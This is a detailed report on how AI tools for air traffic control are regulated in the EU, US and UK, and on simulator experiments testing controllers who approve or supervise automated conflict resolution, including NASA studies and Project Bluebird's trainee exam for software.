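On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI. Concept papers are non-binding guidance that EASA writes before it makes rules. EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the guidance to level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's consultation page has only the proposed version.

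The addition of reinforcement learning matters even for software that only advises. The drones that Zongo and Wei tested used it to learn to keep apart, and a conflict resolver could be trained the same way. Its maker would then depend on the 2026 draft for guidance on the learning method, even if a controller approved every clearance. EASA widened its scope to symbolic AI for a different reason. The agency noted in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods.

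For level 3, mefby describes two substitutes for a supervisor. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. Delegated oversight resembles the backup programs discussed above, and it has the same weakness if the oversight system relies on the same position data as the software it oversees.

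Under the draft, EASA would assign each AI system an assurance level based on the damage a failure could cause, and more critical systems would need more evidence. An EASA board could lower the required level by one step if the AI demonstrably made operations safer overall. mefby adds that this reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Those presumably include a mid-air collision, so software that sends clearances by itself would have difficulty qualifying. Software that only advises controllers might have a better chance, because the applicant can argue that a failure leads only to a bad proposal.

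Applicants could also collect evidence from "shadow operations", in which the software processes real traffic but nobody uses its output. This is an easy way to accumulate some of the hours that a safety case needs. But shadow operations can't show how controllers would respond to the software, and the traffic never reacts to its clearances. If the software would clear a westbound airliner down to 34,000 feet but the controller turns the aircraft instead, engineers have to simulate what would have happened after the descent clearance.

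It is unclear when any of this will become a rule. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, is based on the previous concept paper, which stopped at level 2. Aircraft makers have also been more visible than control centres in the discussion of level 3. The speakers on a panel that EASA (2025) held on human oversight in level 3 AI came from Boeing, Rolls-Royce, Airbus, two research institutions and EASA itself, with none from a service provider.

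### How the AI Act reaches a control room

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 applies them to air traffic control indirectly, by amending the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law. When the European Commission makes certain aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the high-risk requirements "into account" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). EASA drafts the technical rules, so the requirements reach service providers through aviation regulation.

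The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this duty. It added the same paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, a change reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The legislators called it a "technical correction" and left aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

*Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 27 July 2026 for Article 108, 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Only the July 2026 date applies to the route through the Basic Regulation, and it binds the Commission as a rule-maker without setting a deadline for control centres. Control centres' obligations will come from the amended air traffic rules, so the missing second proposal matters more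 to a provider than the dates in the Act.

### Approving the equipment and the change

Even without AI rules, a European provider that wants to install a conflict resolver must comply with Regulation 2017/373. The regulation covers changes to a provider's "functional system", which means its people and procedures as well as its equipment. The provider must notify its authority and prepare a documented argument that the service will remain safe. If the authority chooses to review the change, the provider must wait for approval before putting it into service.

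Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or communicate with pilots, while makers of some other equipment may declare that it complies. Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce the equipment. A conflict resolver would therefore need both an EASA certificate and a safety argument for the control centre that uses it. EASA's terms of reference list all three regulations for amendment, along with the one on controllers' licences.

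An agreed industry standard would make certification easier, because applicants could follow its steps instead of negotiating each one. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, have a joint working group on AI, WG-114/G-34. Its main product is a process standard for developing and approving safety-related products that contain AI. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists the standard as in open consultation in 2025, and Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in 2026.

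Christensen and colleagues also report that researchers have shown that machine learning, such as software that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C on the scale for aircraft systems, which runs from A, the strictest, to E. At levels A and B, standard verification methods are not enough, and AI needs methods of its own. Air traffic software has a separate scale, so this limit does not transfer directly, but a program that can send a clearance to an airliner is unlikely to be at the less strict end of either scale.

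### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) is the main service provider, and a separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, oversees it independently. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) sets out how the ATO manages the risk of a change. Staff describe the system, identify the hazards, and analyse, assess and treat the risk. They predict how much risk will remain, set safety targets and a monitoring plan, and get a signature from someone authorised to accept the risk.

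A change to the airspace system triggers this process, whatever the technology, and the manual's table of contents has no heading for AI. A neural network therefore goes through the same process as a new radar. This lets the ATO assess a decision-support tool without waiting for an AI rule. But assessors have to decide for themselves how much data is enough and what would count as proof that a network behaves well in traffic it wasn't trained on.

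According to the manual, the ATO used to measure safety mainly by whether operations complied with the rules and aircraft kept their separation. It now intends to rely more on risk data because it found that compliant operations sometimes introduced risk. An AI trial without a loss of separation would therefore be useful evidence of safety, but not sufficient on its own. For instance, the software might routinely leave aircraft exactly 5 miles apart, which is legal but leaves no room for a pilot who turns late.

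The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing assurance methods and doesn't offer an approval procedure. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Learned AI is much easier to assure because tests done before it enters service still apply to the program in use. The roadmap also recommends introducing AI incrementally, starting where the risk is low, and using industry standards. It warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it. Unlike EASA, the FAA did not build its roadmap around levels of human authority.

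The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 in domestic law when it left the EU, so NATS has to make a safety argument for a change much as a European provider does. The EU's 2023 equipment rules came later and do not apply in the UK. The CAA published a strategy for AI in 2024 that builds on the British government's general principles: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. These principles are sensible, but they need much more detail before an engineer can test a conflict resolver against them.

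### One program, three applications

Suppose a manufacturer has trained a neural network to resolve conflicts, and a European provider wants to use it for en-route control. For the head-on pair, the network always produces the same clearance, a descent to 34,000 feet. The provider could apply to use it as an adviser, a supervised actor or an autonomous actor. The table lists what each application would probably need, based on EASA's themes and the existing air traffic rules. Each column adds to the requirements in the column to its left.

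| | Adviser (level 1B) | Supervised actor (level 2) | Autonomous actor (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Operational design domain, representative data, tests of accuracy and robustness | A higher assurance level; proof that clearances reach the right aircraft unaltered | Proof that the software and its backups are safe without human correction |
| People | Proof that controllers reject bad proposals; training; readable explanations | Proof that supervisors notice errors and override them in time; a plan to preserve skills | Level 3A: proof that alerts come early enough for a person to take over. Level 3B: a replacement for every task the person did |
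| Failure | Proof that controllers can manage if the tool stops | Proof that supervisors can take over all the traffic, or that a backup can | An independent oversight system and a safe state that needs no controller |
| After approval | Monitoring of errors and of how controllers use the tool | Monitoring of overrides, including late and missed ones | Monitoring that detects errors nobody saw at the time |
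| Route in the EU | Existing air traffic rules, with AI specifications in draft | Existing air traffic rules, with AI specifications in draft and amendments for air traffic missing | **No approval route**: draft guidance only |
| Route in the US | Existing ATO process, with no criteria specific to AI | The same process, but the rules for controllers would need rewriting | **No dedicated approval route** |

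Only the adviser version resembles a normal project. Its hardest new requirement is probably proving that controllers reject bad proposals. The provider needs to give controllers wrong proposals in a simulator and count how many they accept, because a survey in which controllers say they like the tool would not be proof.

Moving the software from adviser to supervised actor changes little in the code, since the program transmits the clearance instead of displaying it, but it changes the safety argument a great deal. According to mefby's summary, the human at level 2 can override "at any moment", so the provider would have to show that an override still works after transmission, or delay each clearance long enough for the supervisor to stop it. A delay protects against the software's mistakes but increases the danger when a conflict is urgent.

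The supervised version also conflicts with rules that have nothing to do with AI. The FAA's rules make ensuring separation the controller's first duty, so somebody has to decide whether a supervising controller has failed in that duty when the software makes a mistake. A provider could keep the controller responsible for everything, but controllers might reasonably object to being held responsible for clearances they had only a few seconds to stop.

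Level 3 adds unresolved questions to the difficulty of producing enough evidence. EASA wants authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation, but gives no answer in its conference paper. There is also no settled method for showing that an oversight system is an adequate substitute for a person. A provider could still run the software in shadow operations or discuss a trial with its authority, but it would have no list of requirements to meet. In the US, the ATO could in principle put even this version through its five steps, but it is hard to imagine who would sign for the remaining risk without criteria for judging it.

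The gap in requirements between the applications gives providers an incentive to choose the advisory system and to describe other systems as advisory.

### When the approver approves everything

Critics can object that a human approver in name only reduces the paperwork without reducing the risk. A provider could install the network as a level 1B tool but give controllers so much traffic that they have no time to check its proposals. The provider would then be running something close to a level 2 system with only the evidence required for level 1.

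Parts of EASA's approach leave room for this. The levels depend on who formally makes the decision, and an applicant can argue for a lower assurance level because a controller stands between the software and the aircraft. EASA also suggests that AI tools used inside approved organisations may need no qualification of their own if people "fully and independently" verify the output. That makes sense for the tool in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which suggests possible hazards to safety analysts. The paper classifies it as level 1A because an expert reviews every output before it enters any certification document. That expert can spend an afternoon on a doubtful scenario, but a controller checking a descent has only seconds, and the traffic display may contain the same wrong position that the software used.

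EASA states in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also ties the amount of evidence required to the risk and to how much people rely on the AI. Under that principle, a provider should have to produce strong evidence if controllers approve everything the software proposes, because they are relying on it heavily.

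The objection is also overstated, because a careless approver is better than none. In the earlier calculation, the controller who accepted half the proposals unchecked still stopped almost half of the dangerous ones. That reduces risk, though by much less than the 99% that a safety case might assume.

EASA's paper doesn't specify how many wrong proposals controllers may miss before the approval step stops counting as a safeguard, so two authorities could read the same sentence and accept very different evidence. The objection seems right about the incentive but wrong about the principle. If authorities applied EASA's stated approach strictly, it would catch controllers whose approval is only nominal, but they can apply it strictly only if they ask for measured miss rates.

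Regulators could also look beyond the individual controller. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example. Experienced controllers would continually test the AI, gather reports from across the sectors to find common errors, and decide when to use it. Engineers would then trace the causes of those errors. A controller who sees a dangerous proposal once in 18 months, as in the earlier example, can't recognise a pattern. A team that collected reports from all 300 controllers could see such a proposal every two days, if the controllers noticed them.

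Monitoring after approval can't fully show whether controllers still check the software's proposals. If they accept 99.9% of them, they may have stopped checking, or the software may be good. A provider can tell the difference by inserting errors on purpose, but it has to do this in a simulator rather than with real airliners. Controllers in a simulator know that someone is testing them and may well be more careful than they are during normal work.

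## Experiments on controllers who decide and controllers who supervise

A safety case that relies on a controller to catch the software's errors needs a figure for how often controllers miss them. Real-time simulations are the main way to get that figure, and researchers have run them for more than 25 years. These studies have usually measured how soon controllers notice a conflict, how busy they feel and how well they know the traffic, which all affect the miss rate but don't measure it directly.

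### Watching traffic instead of controlling it

Around 2000, a proposal called free flight would have made pilots responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. Controllers would have watched and stepped in only if something went wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman tested how this would affect controllers in a 2001 experiment. A later summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, gives the experiment's design and figures.

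Fewer than 20 certified controllers took part, and each worked both as an active controller and as a monitor, with an average of 11 or 17 aircraft. Active controllers found conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them, while monitors only clicked a button when they spotted one. The researchers used the same traffic for both roles but rotated the map and changed the call signs, so that any difference would come from the role rather than the conflicts.

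With 17 aircraft, controllers took almost two minutes longer to detect a conflict when they were monitoring. The head-on airliners in the earlier example lost separation after 100 seconds, so this delay would use up all the available time. With 11 aircraft, monitoring caused no delay. Monitors recalled fewer of the aircraft's altitudes (6%, against 17% for active controllers), but the difference was only marginally significant.

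The controllers' role had no significant effect on how many conflicts they missed altogether, but they missed far more in heavier traffic, 15% with 11 aircraft and 65% with 17. A real sector couldn't operate if controllers missed 65% of conflicts, so a safety case can't use these percentages directly. The simulated airspace lacked much of the structure that controllers normally use to predict where aircraft will meet, and Metzger and Parasuraman accepted that experience with such airspace might reduce the delay.

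Controllers reported about the same workload when monitoring as when actively controlling traffic, perhaps because monitors had to search harder while active controllers also had to resolve what they found.

The controllers who monitored were watching pilots rather than software. Metzger and Parasuraman treated the two as equivalent because both take the decision away from the controller. That seems reasonable for attention and memory, but controllers might trust software more or less than they trust pilots, and this experiment couldn't show which.

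### When the aid is wrong

In a study published in 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft, again in simulated free flight. In one experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and reported less mental workload with it. In the other the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

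The safety calculation multiplied the software's errors by the chance that a controller misses them. This experiment suggests that having the software raises that chance, so a controller and an aid are not two independent checks. The experiment is evidence of the direction of the effect, but the size would vary with the aid, the traffic and how often the controllers had seen the aid fail.

A useful estimate of the size would need far more errors than a normal experiment contains. By the rule of three, which works for trials as well as hours, researchers must present about 300 dangerous proposals and see every one rejected to be 95% confident that controllers miss fewer than 1%. With 12 controllers and one dangerous proposal per hour-long session, each controller needs 25 sessions, which takes a lot of controllers' time when service providers are already short of staff. Putting five dangerous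 proposals into every session cuts this to five sessions, but then a controller sees one every 12 minutes, compared with about one every 18 months in the earlier example of a country with 300 controllers.

Controllers who see an error every 12 minutes learn to look for errors, so an affordable experiment probably makes them seem more vigilant than they would be in service. Its miss rate is best treated as a lower limit on the rate in service.

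### NASA's supervised software

Erzberger's plan for software that separates en route traffic by itself got its first test with human participants in August 2007, at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Homola (2008), the software detected the conflicts, and four recently retired controllers and five students with some knowledge of aviation were responsible for resolving them. The help they had ranged from a manual planning tool to fully automated resolution, and traffic ranged from normal to three times normal.

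Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2010), in *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, review a 2007 study and its successors. In the 2007 study, automation made the simulated traffic safer and more efficient, especially at the higher traffic levels, and reduced workload. But five of the nine participants were students, so the study is better evidence about the software than about controllers.

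In 2008 the researchers simulated two and three times normal traffic to study conflicts that got past the main program. Controllers dealt with these late conflicts either with or without support from the backup program, TSAFE (Homola, Mercer and colleagues, 2009, *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations*). The main program resolved 98% of the conflicts it handled, but only 75% of the late conflicts were resolved. Heavy traffic, which leaves few clear paths and little time to find one, is a more likely cause of the failures than distraction by other work. Workload was generally low, and dealing with late conflicts was one of the controllers' few remaining jobs.

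The 2010 simulation was closer to a working control room. Six FAA managers who were current on radar and four recently retired controllers staffed four sectors at about 1.5 and 2 times normal traffic. The software sent its solutions directly to aircraft, but referred any turn of more than 31 degrees or altitude change of more than 2,200 feet to the controller. If a conflict was still unresolved two minutes before the aircraft would lose separation, TSAFE sent a turn automatically. The design was therefore human-on-the-loop, except that larger manoeuvres were left to the controller.

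Homola and colleagues report that over 99% of conflicts were resolved. But at twice normal traffic, the four sectors had more than 100 conflicts in each half-hour run, so even a 1% failure rate means about one loss of separation every half hour. There were 20 losses of separation, all but two at the higher traffic level. In 14 of them, aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other without enough vertical separation. The other six were milder, at between 4.5 and 5 miles.

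The controllers' average workload ratings stayed low, between 1.8 and 2.3 on a scale from one to six. Even so, they rated the operation as safe only 68% of the time at twice normal traffic, compared with 91% at the lower traffic level. A supervisor can evidently have little to do and still think the situation is unsafe, so low workload is a poor argument for a supervisory design.

One participant said controller and automation seemed to have "fought against each other at times". The complaint was mainly about TSAFE's automatic turns. A controller who notices a conflict two and a half minutes ahead can issue a clearance and risk TSAFE sending another, or wait and hope that TSAFE's turn is good. Dekker and Woods (*To Intervene or not to Intervene*) ran an experiment with controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the "dilemma of management by exception", their term for the difficulty of a job that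 consists of intervening. The fixed deadline suggested earlier, by which the software must act or show its plan, would help here too, but it would have to fall well over two minutes before the conflict.

### Approving and supervising in the same simulation

NASA's 2012 simulation is the most direct comparison of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control in this series. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes four stages of automation, each with more traffic than the last. Seven FAA managers, one recently retired, took the main roles. Five each controlled a sector, and two supervised the control room. Each stage had six 40-minute runs.

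| Stage | Aircraft per sector at peak | Aircraft with data link | What the software did | What the controller did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | None | Flagged conflicts | Resolved them by voice |
| Minimum | 22 | 25% | Also handled routine handoffs for aircraft with data link and checked the controller's plans for conflicts | Resolved conflicts by voice |
| Moderate | 27 | 50% | Also proposed solutions on request and showed TSAFE's advice | Accepted, changed or ignored the proposals |
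| Maximum | 36 | All | Sent most solutions itself, including TSAFE's | Supervised, and resolved what the software referred |

The software detected 2,323 conflicts, and 25 ended in a loss of separation. Fifteen of those were in the Moderate stage. The Baseline and Maximum stages had the same number, at most five each, even though the Maximum stage had twice the traffic. Controllers reported the lowest workload in the Maximum stage and found it highly acceptable. In the Moderate stage, they rated the operation unsafe 40% of the time.

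Supervision therefore did better than approval. This seems to contradict Metzger and Parasuraman because the two experiments measured different things. Metzger and Parasuraman measured how soon a person noticed a conflict without help from software, while NASA measured whether the aircraft stayed apart when software resolved most of the conflicts. Software that resolves nearly every conflict will produce a good result even if its supervisor is slow, so the slowness affects the result only when the software fails. The Maximum stage is good evidence that the software worked in the simulator, but much weaker evidence about whether the supervisors would have kept the aircraft apart if it had failed.

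The comparison between the stages is also confounded. In the Moderate stage, controllers had 50% more traffic than today, and only half the aircraft had data link, so they had to keep track of which aircraft they could reach by text. In the Maximum stage, every aircraft had data link. Controllers also had the most practice by the Maximum stage, because the researchers ran the stages in order of increasing automation. They chose this order because participants in preparatory runs had trouble remembering how the stages differed.

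Still, keeping a person in the loop is not necessarily the cautious choice. The Moderate stage had only three-quarters as many aircraft as the Maximum stage but about as many conflicts, and Mercer and colleagues suspect that the controllers' own clearances created some of them. A provider that introduces a tool for proposing solutions and raises traffic at the same time could end up less safe than it is now, even if a controller approves every clearance.

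In the Maximum stage, controllers and software were jointly responsible for separation, but a controller would not be held accountable for a loss of separation if the software had failed to detect the conflict, raise an alert or issue a TSAFE instruction. This is fair to the controller, but it also means that the design did not rely on the controller to catch what the software missed. A safety case for it would have to show that the software and its backup are safe almost by themselves. The paper describes no run in which the software stopped working with 36 aircraft in a sector, more than twice the 15 that Erzberger thought one controller could safely monitor.

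Traffic in these simulations was also heavy, whereas Maastricht's engineers want software to handle the hours when almost nothing is flying and a supervisor's problem is boredom. Bainbridge's evidence suggests that attention fades after half an hour, and most of NASA's runs were not much longer than that, at an hour or less. The longest runs, in 2010, lasted three hours, but *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes sessions with storms and arrival schedules to manage, so they were not boring.

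### Letting software find the conflicts

In a more modest use of automation, software finds the conflicts and the controller resolves them. NASA tested this in May 2015 with eight retired controllers. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues compared ordinary control with a condition in which the radar screen stayed blank until the software detected a conflict. All the traffic then appeared, with the two aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. Such a display would not be used in practice, but it removes the controller from detection completely, which a normal display with alerts does not.

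Controllers who found the conflicts themselves issued a clearance within 30 seconds in 59% of cases, compared with 49% when the software found them. This is probably because looking for conflicts gives controllers a picture of the traffic that they use to resolve the conflicts.

The result did not hold when Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, excluded the 20-minute runs and analysed only the 60-minute ones, where the shares were 53% and 51%. The difference in average time was in the opposite direction, at 68 seconds when controllers found the conflicts and 45 seconds when the software did, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that controllers were more engaged in the short runs and more tired by manual work in the long ones.

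An effect that depends on session length could have a real cause, or it could be noise from a sample of eight people. The timing is also a problem, because in ordinary control the clock started when the controller pressed a key to report a conflict, and controllers may have forgotten to press it at once. They also sometimes delayed a clearance on purpose to fit it into a larger plan, whereas with the blank screen they tended to fix each conflict as it appeared. Speed is therefore a doubtful measure of quality here, because a controller who waits may be doing the better job.

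The times are more useful for checking whether a supervisor has enough time to act. In the example of the head-on pair, the supervisor had 40 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do. In this experiment, controllers took about 45 seconds on average to issue a clearance with the conflict already highlighted. They usually had more than 200 seconds before the loss of separation and no reason to hurry, so they could probably have been faster in an emergency. But a supervisor gets no such alert when the software has missed the conflict.

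Workload was clearly lower when the software found the conflicts. On the same six-point scale, it was 1.7 instead of 2.5 at normal traffic, and 2.1 instead of 3.1 with 20% more traffic. Most of the other experiments also found lower workload when automation worked well. This is unsurprising, since a controller whose screen is blank has no traffic to watch.

Results are less consistent for situation awareness, the controller's understanding of what the traffic is doing and what it will do next. The controllers with the blank screen answered questions about the traffic roughly as accurately as before, but took 7.1 seconds instead of 6.1. In the 2001 experiment, controllers who monitored remembered fewer altitudes. But in the 2012 simulation, controllers rated their own awareness highest in the most automated stage. That rating combined how well they understood the situation with how much attention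 they had to spare and how much the work demanded, so a supervisor with little to do would score well almost regardless of understanding. Tests of knowledge deserve more weight than self-ratings.

### Which flights controllers would hand over

Mercer and colleagues ended their account of the 2012 simulation by asking whether the Moderate stage would have gone better if the software had taken full responsibility for the aircraft with data link and left the others to the controller. Researchers at TU Delft have studied a similar division of flights with professional controllers from Maastricht.

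In the first of the Delft experiments that de Rooij reports, controllers could delegate any flight to the automation. They mostly ignored the simulator's suggestions about which flights to delegate. Most also rejected the simplest division, in which the software controls one area and the controller another. They preferred to divide flights by how much each interacts with others.

That preference is only practical if software can predict which flights a controller would call complex. To test this, De Rooij took snapshots of real traffic, added one flight to each and asked controllers to rate the difficulty of that flight alone. The controllers disagreed about moderately difficult flights but could reliably pick out the easiest and hardest ones, so a provider might be able to use one rule for all controllers. The main source of difficulty was the chance that the flight would come near others.

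The last experiment, the largest and most realistic, compared two rules for assigning flights, one based on traffic flows and the other on interactions. Controllers preferred the interaction-based rule, which also made the traffic slightly more efficient. Conflicts between a flight run by software and one run by the controller remained a difficulty. De Rooij concluded that the software should be able to give every instruction a controller can, and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors on handing over traffic. Otherwise the controller has to work around software that doesn't follow the local rules.

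NASA's results support handing the easy flights to software first. In the 2010 study, the sector with the most operational errors, seven, was one of the smallest and had the third-highest traffic, but it contained busy arrival and departure routes where climbing and descending aircraft kept crossing the paths of level ones. It also accounted for 55% of TSAFE's last-minute turns. Participants asked for direct control of climbing and descending aircraft. In the 2015 study, controllers were slower to resolve conflicts that involved a climb or descent, whether they or the software had found them, although most of the conflicts were between level aircraft.

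These experiments used different software, airspace and participants, so their agreement is more convincing than any single result. Level flights that stay away from other traffic are the natural place to start automating, and both people and software have the most trouble with climbing and descending traffic. The evidence doesn't show that a controller could take over the software's share of the work if the software failed.

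### Whether controllers should accept more advice

The controllers in Delft ignored suggestions about which flights to delegate. Designers look for ways to make such advice more acceptable, since a tool that controllers ignore wastes money. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explores automation that suits the individual, for example by solving a conflict the way that controller would. Some controllers prefer to turn aircraft and others prefer to change their altitude, so a sound proposal can still seem wrong to the person who has to approve it. De Rooij also thought controllers might more readily accept software that works the way they do.

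Acceptance is a risky target, however, because a controller who accepts more good proposals may also accept more bad ones. Suppose advice in a familiar style raises the acceptance of good proposals from 80% to 95%, and of dangerous ones from 1% to 3%. Controllers would be happier and faster, but three times as many dangerous clearances would reach aircraft. An experiment that included only good proposals would measure the improvement but could not detect the increase in dangerous clearances.

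Imitation also makes the controller a less independent check on the software. If the software has learned to solve conflicts like a controller who tends to underestimate how fast aircraft descend, it may make the same mistake, and that controller is the person least likely to notice. Advice in a colleague's style would be more irritating but might be safer. The best test of a style is whether it helps controllers tell good proposals from bad ones, so researchers should report acceptance rates for good and bad proposals separately.

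### One controller where there used to be two

In autumn 2023, researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tested whether one controller with better tools could do the work of the two who usually share a European en route sector. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm et al., 2025) reports the measurements.

Seven controllers from Germany and Austria, with an average of almost nine years of experience, managed traffic in a simulated Maastricht sector. They worked first in pairs, as is normal, and then alone with six support tools. They did both at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity, which is the most traffic it is supposed to handle. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers analysed 47 minutes of it. Actors playing pilots and neighbouring controllers added complications such as a sick passenger, a request for a different altitude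 or a failed data link.

One of the tools proposed a conflict-free path when the controller asked for it, which keeps the human in the loop. Another automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they created no conflict, so the software made that decision. Others highlighted aircraft that needed attention within five minutes, showed where traffic would become dense, listed the conditions for handing aircraft over, or used sounds to signal events such as an aircraft entering the sector.

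Hunger and colleagues found that having one controller work a sector alone had no negative effect on safety, workload, situation awareness, efficiency or the environment at up to 80% of capacity. They estimate that it could raise cost efficiency by 40%, before the cost of the tools. The lack of negative effects is encouraging, but it rests on some generous assumptions. Every simulated aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link, and crews answered about as quickly as they would by voice. Erzberger, by comparison, had allowed up to two minutes for a data link exchange.

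The researchers also chose 80% because they assumed it would feel like 100% to controllers who didn't know the sector or the system. They may be right, but unfamiliarity makes the work harder in a different way than extra traffic does. Controllers new to the sector have to look up where an aircraft should leave it. Those who know the sector don't need to look this up, but at full capacity they have no time to act on what they know.

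The safety result is the weakest part of the experiment. Seven controllers each did two analysed runs alone, for a total of about 11 hours. Even if no aircraft had lost separation, the rule of three would put the true rate only below about one loss every 3.7 hours. Comparing these runs with the two-controller runs doesn't help much, because losses of separation should be rare in both. The experiment found no sign that the idea was plainly unworkable, which it could have detected.

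The experiment did not measure the second controller's value as a check. A colleague may notice a misheard altitude once in many shifts, so 11 hours is too short to count such catches. Hunger and colleagues recommend further tests at other traffic levels, in abnormal conditions and with several single-controller sectors that depend on each other. In that last arrangement, controllers who need to coordinate an aircraft's route will each be working alone, and one storm could make both busy at once.

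## Simulator tests of software that controls traffic by itself

In NASA's simulations, software resolved nearly every conflict, but controllers handled the cases it referred to them. Those experiments do not show whether software could do a tactical controller's whole job alone. The most direct evidence comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Its researchers gave two programs a version of the exam that NATS sets its own trainees, and neither passed. One program, Hawk, failed its second attempt only on safety, even though it kept the aircraft separated.

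### A trainee exam for software

New en route trainees at NATS spend five months on a basic course. Besides classroom work, they control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway, with people playing the pilots. In 15 workshops over a year, controllers and instructors helped the researchers turn the course into what Carvell and colleagues call Machine Basic Training. A program can practise on the training exercises as often as its developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees.

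The exercises run in a digital twin, a simulation built from records of the real system and checked against them. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The twin is based on more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also imitate the simulator at NATS's training college.

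For each of the three half-hour exam runs, an instructor gives every skill one of four grades, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explains the grade in writing. The assessor then rates each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory overall. There is no pass mark, but a candidate with one unsatisfactory rating fails the exam. An isolated slip rarely fails a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique can.

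### How Hawk and Falcon did

Hawk follows rules arranged in a decision tree, which its developers built after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and get aircraft up to their cruising levels. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, according to Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

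Falcon searches for a plan instead. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points with a level at each, and improves the paths by generating many variations, favouring the best and varying those again. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon finds its most efficient path and identifies the aircraft that would conflict with it. It then adds any aircraft that would conflict with those, and plans the whole group together.

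The table gives the assessor's ratings.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling: using headings and levels effectively | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination: handing aircraft over as agreed with the next sector | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

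Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit level a fixed requirement of every plan. Hawk did not guarantee the exit level, and in January three of its aircraft left the sector at the wrong level. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August all its aircraft left at the right level.

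That is fast progress for seven months' work on a set of hand-written rules. However, Hawk seems to have faced the same three exercises both times, and its developers had read detailed reports on the first attempt, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic. The January results may also understate what the programs could do. According to an account of the trials published by CANSO, the trade association for service providers, one program failed because it lacked processing power, not because of its logic.

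### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

Falcon's assessor recorded no losses of separation but "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, also with no losses of separation. Controllers distinguish between maintaining separation, which means the aircraft stay far enough apart, and ensuring it, which means giving clearances that will keep them apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or nobody gives further instructions.

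Suppose an airliner at 38,000 feet has to descend to 30,000, across the path of another flying level at 34,000. The software predicts that the first airliner will descend at 2,000 feet per minute. At that rate, it would be 1,000 feet below the second after two and a half minutes, half a minute before the two came within 5 miles of each other. The software therefore clears it to descend directly to 30,000 feet, and the aircraft stay separated if the prediction is right.

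But descent rates are hard to predict. When Pepper and colleagues tested their own predictor on a week of real traffic, its predictions for Boeing 737-800s were off by an average of 566 feet per minute. If the airliner descends that much more slowly than expected, it will be only about 300 feet below the other aircraft when they come within 5 miles. A well-taught trainee would first clear the airliner to 35,000 feet, then let it continue down once the two had passed each other. That clearance is safe at any rate of descent, even if the radio fails.

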